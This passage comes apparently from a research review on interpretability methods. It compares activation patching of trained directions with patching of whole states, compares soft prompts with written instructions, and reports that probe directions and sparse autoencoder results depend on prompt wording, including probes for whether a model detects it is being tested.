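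The training objective also matters. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine cases in which patching one trained direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. In GPT-2's residual stream, for example, patching the direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Training that rewards a larger effect selects such parts. When they trained towards the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that successfully patching a trained direction shows what that direction can make a network do, while patching the whole state shows what the network does itself.

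For soft prompts, the written instruction can take the place of the whole state in the comparison. The April study trained its prompts to match the instruction's output probabilities, so training didn't reward them for having a stronger effect than the instruction. Many soft prompts are trained only to make the right label as probable as possible, which leaves more room for exaggeration. Even with the April study's better objective, the two conciseness prompts activated different features, so matching the instruction's effect doesn't guarantee that a soft prompt works through the same mechanism.

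### How much the reference depends on its wording

To compare a soft prompt with "the model's own" representation of a concept, researchers first have to measure that representation, and the result depends on the prompts they use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers get such a direction by subtracting the model's average activity on ordinary prompts from its average activity on prompts that announce a test. Noël combined six wordings for the test with six for ordinary use and kept the tasks the same.

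Two directions calculated from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. For four Qwen models, the correlation between score and size was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Noël criticizes the method of measurement, not the idea that models can represent being tested. About a quarter of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings.

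Sparse autoencoder results sometimes depend on wording too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a sentiment experiment on Gemma-2-2B in which the gain was 37.19 points with one prompt template and 2.96 with another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), however, small changes to the template did not noticeably affect features that detect whether a question is answerable.

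The April study took its 532 features from a single wording, "Be concise." A person would consider "Keep your answers short" almost the same instruction, but nobody has reported how many of the 532 features it activates. The framed soft prompt activates 36 of them, which is very few if the paraphrase activates 400, but similar to the paraphrase if it activates 50.
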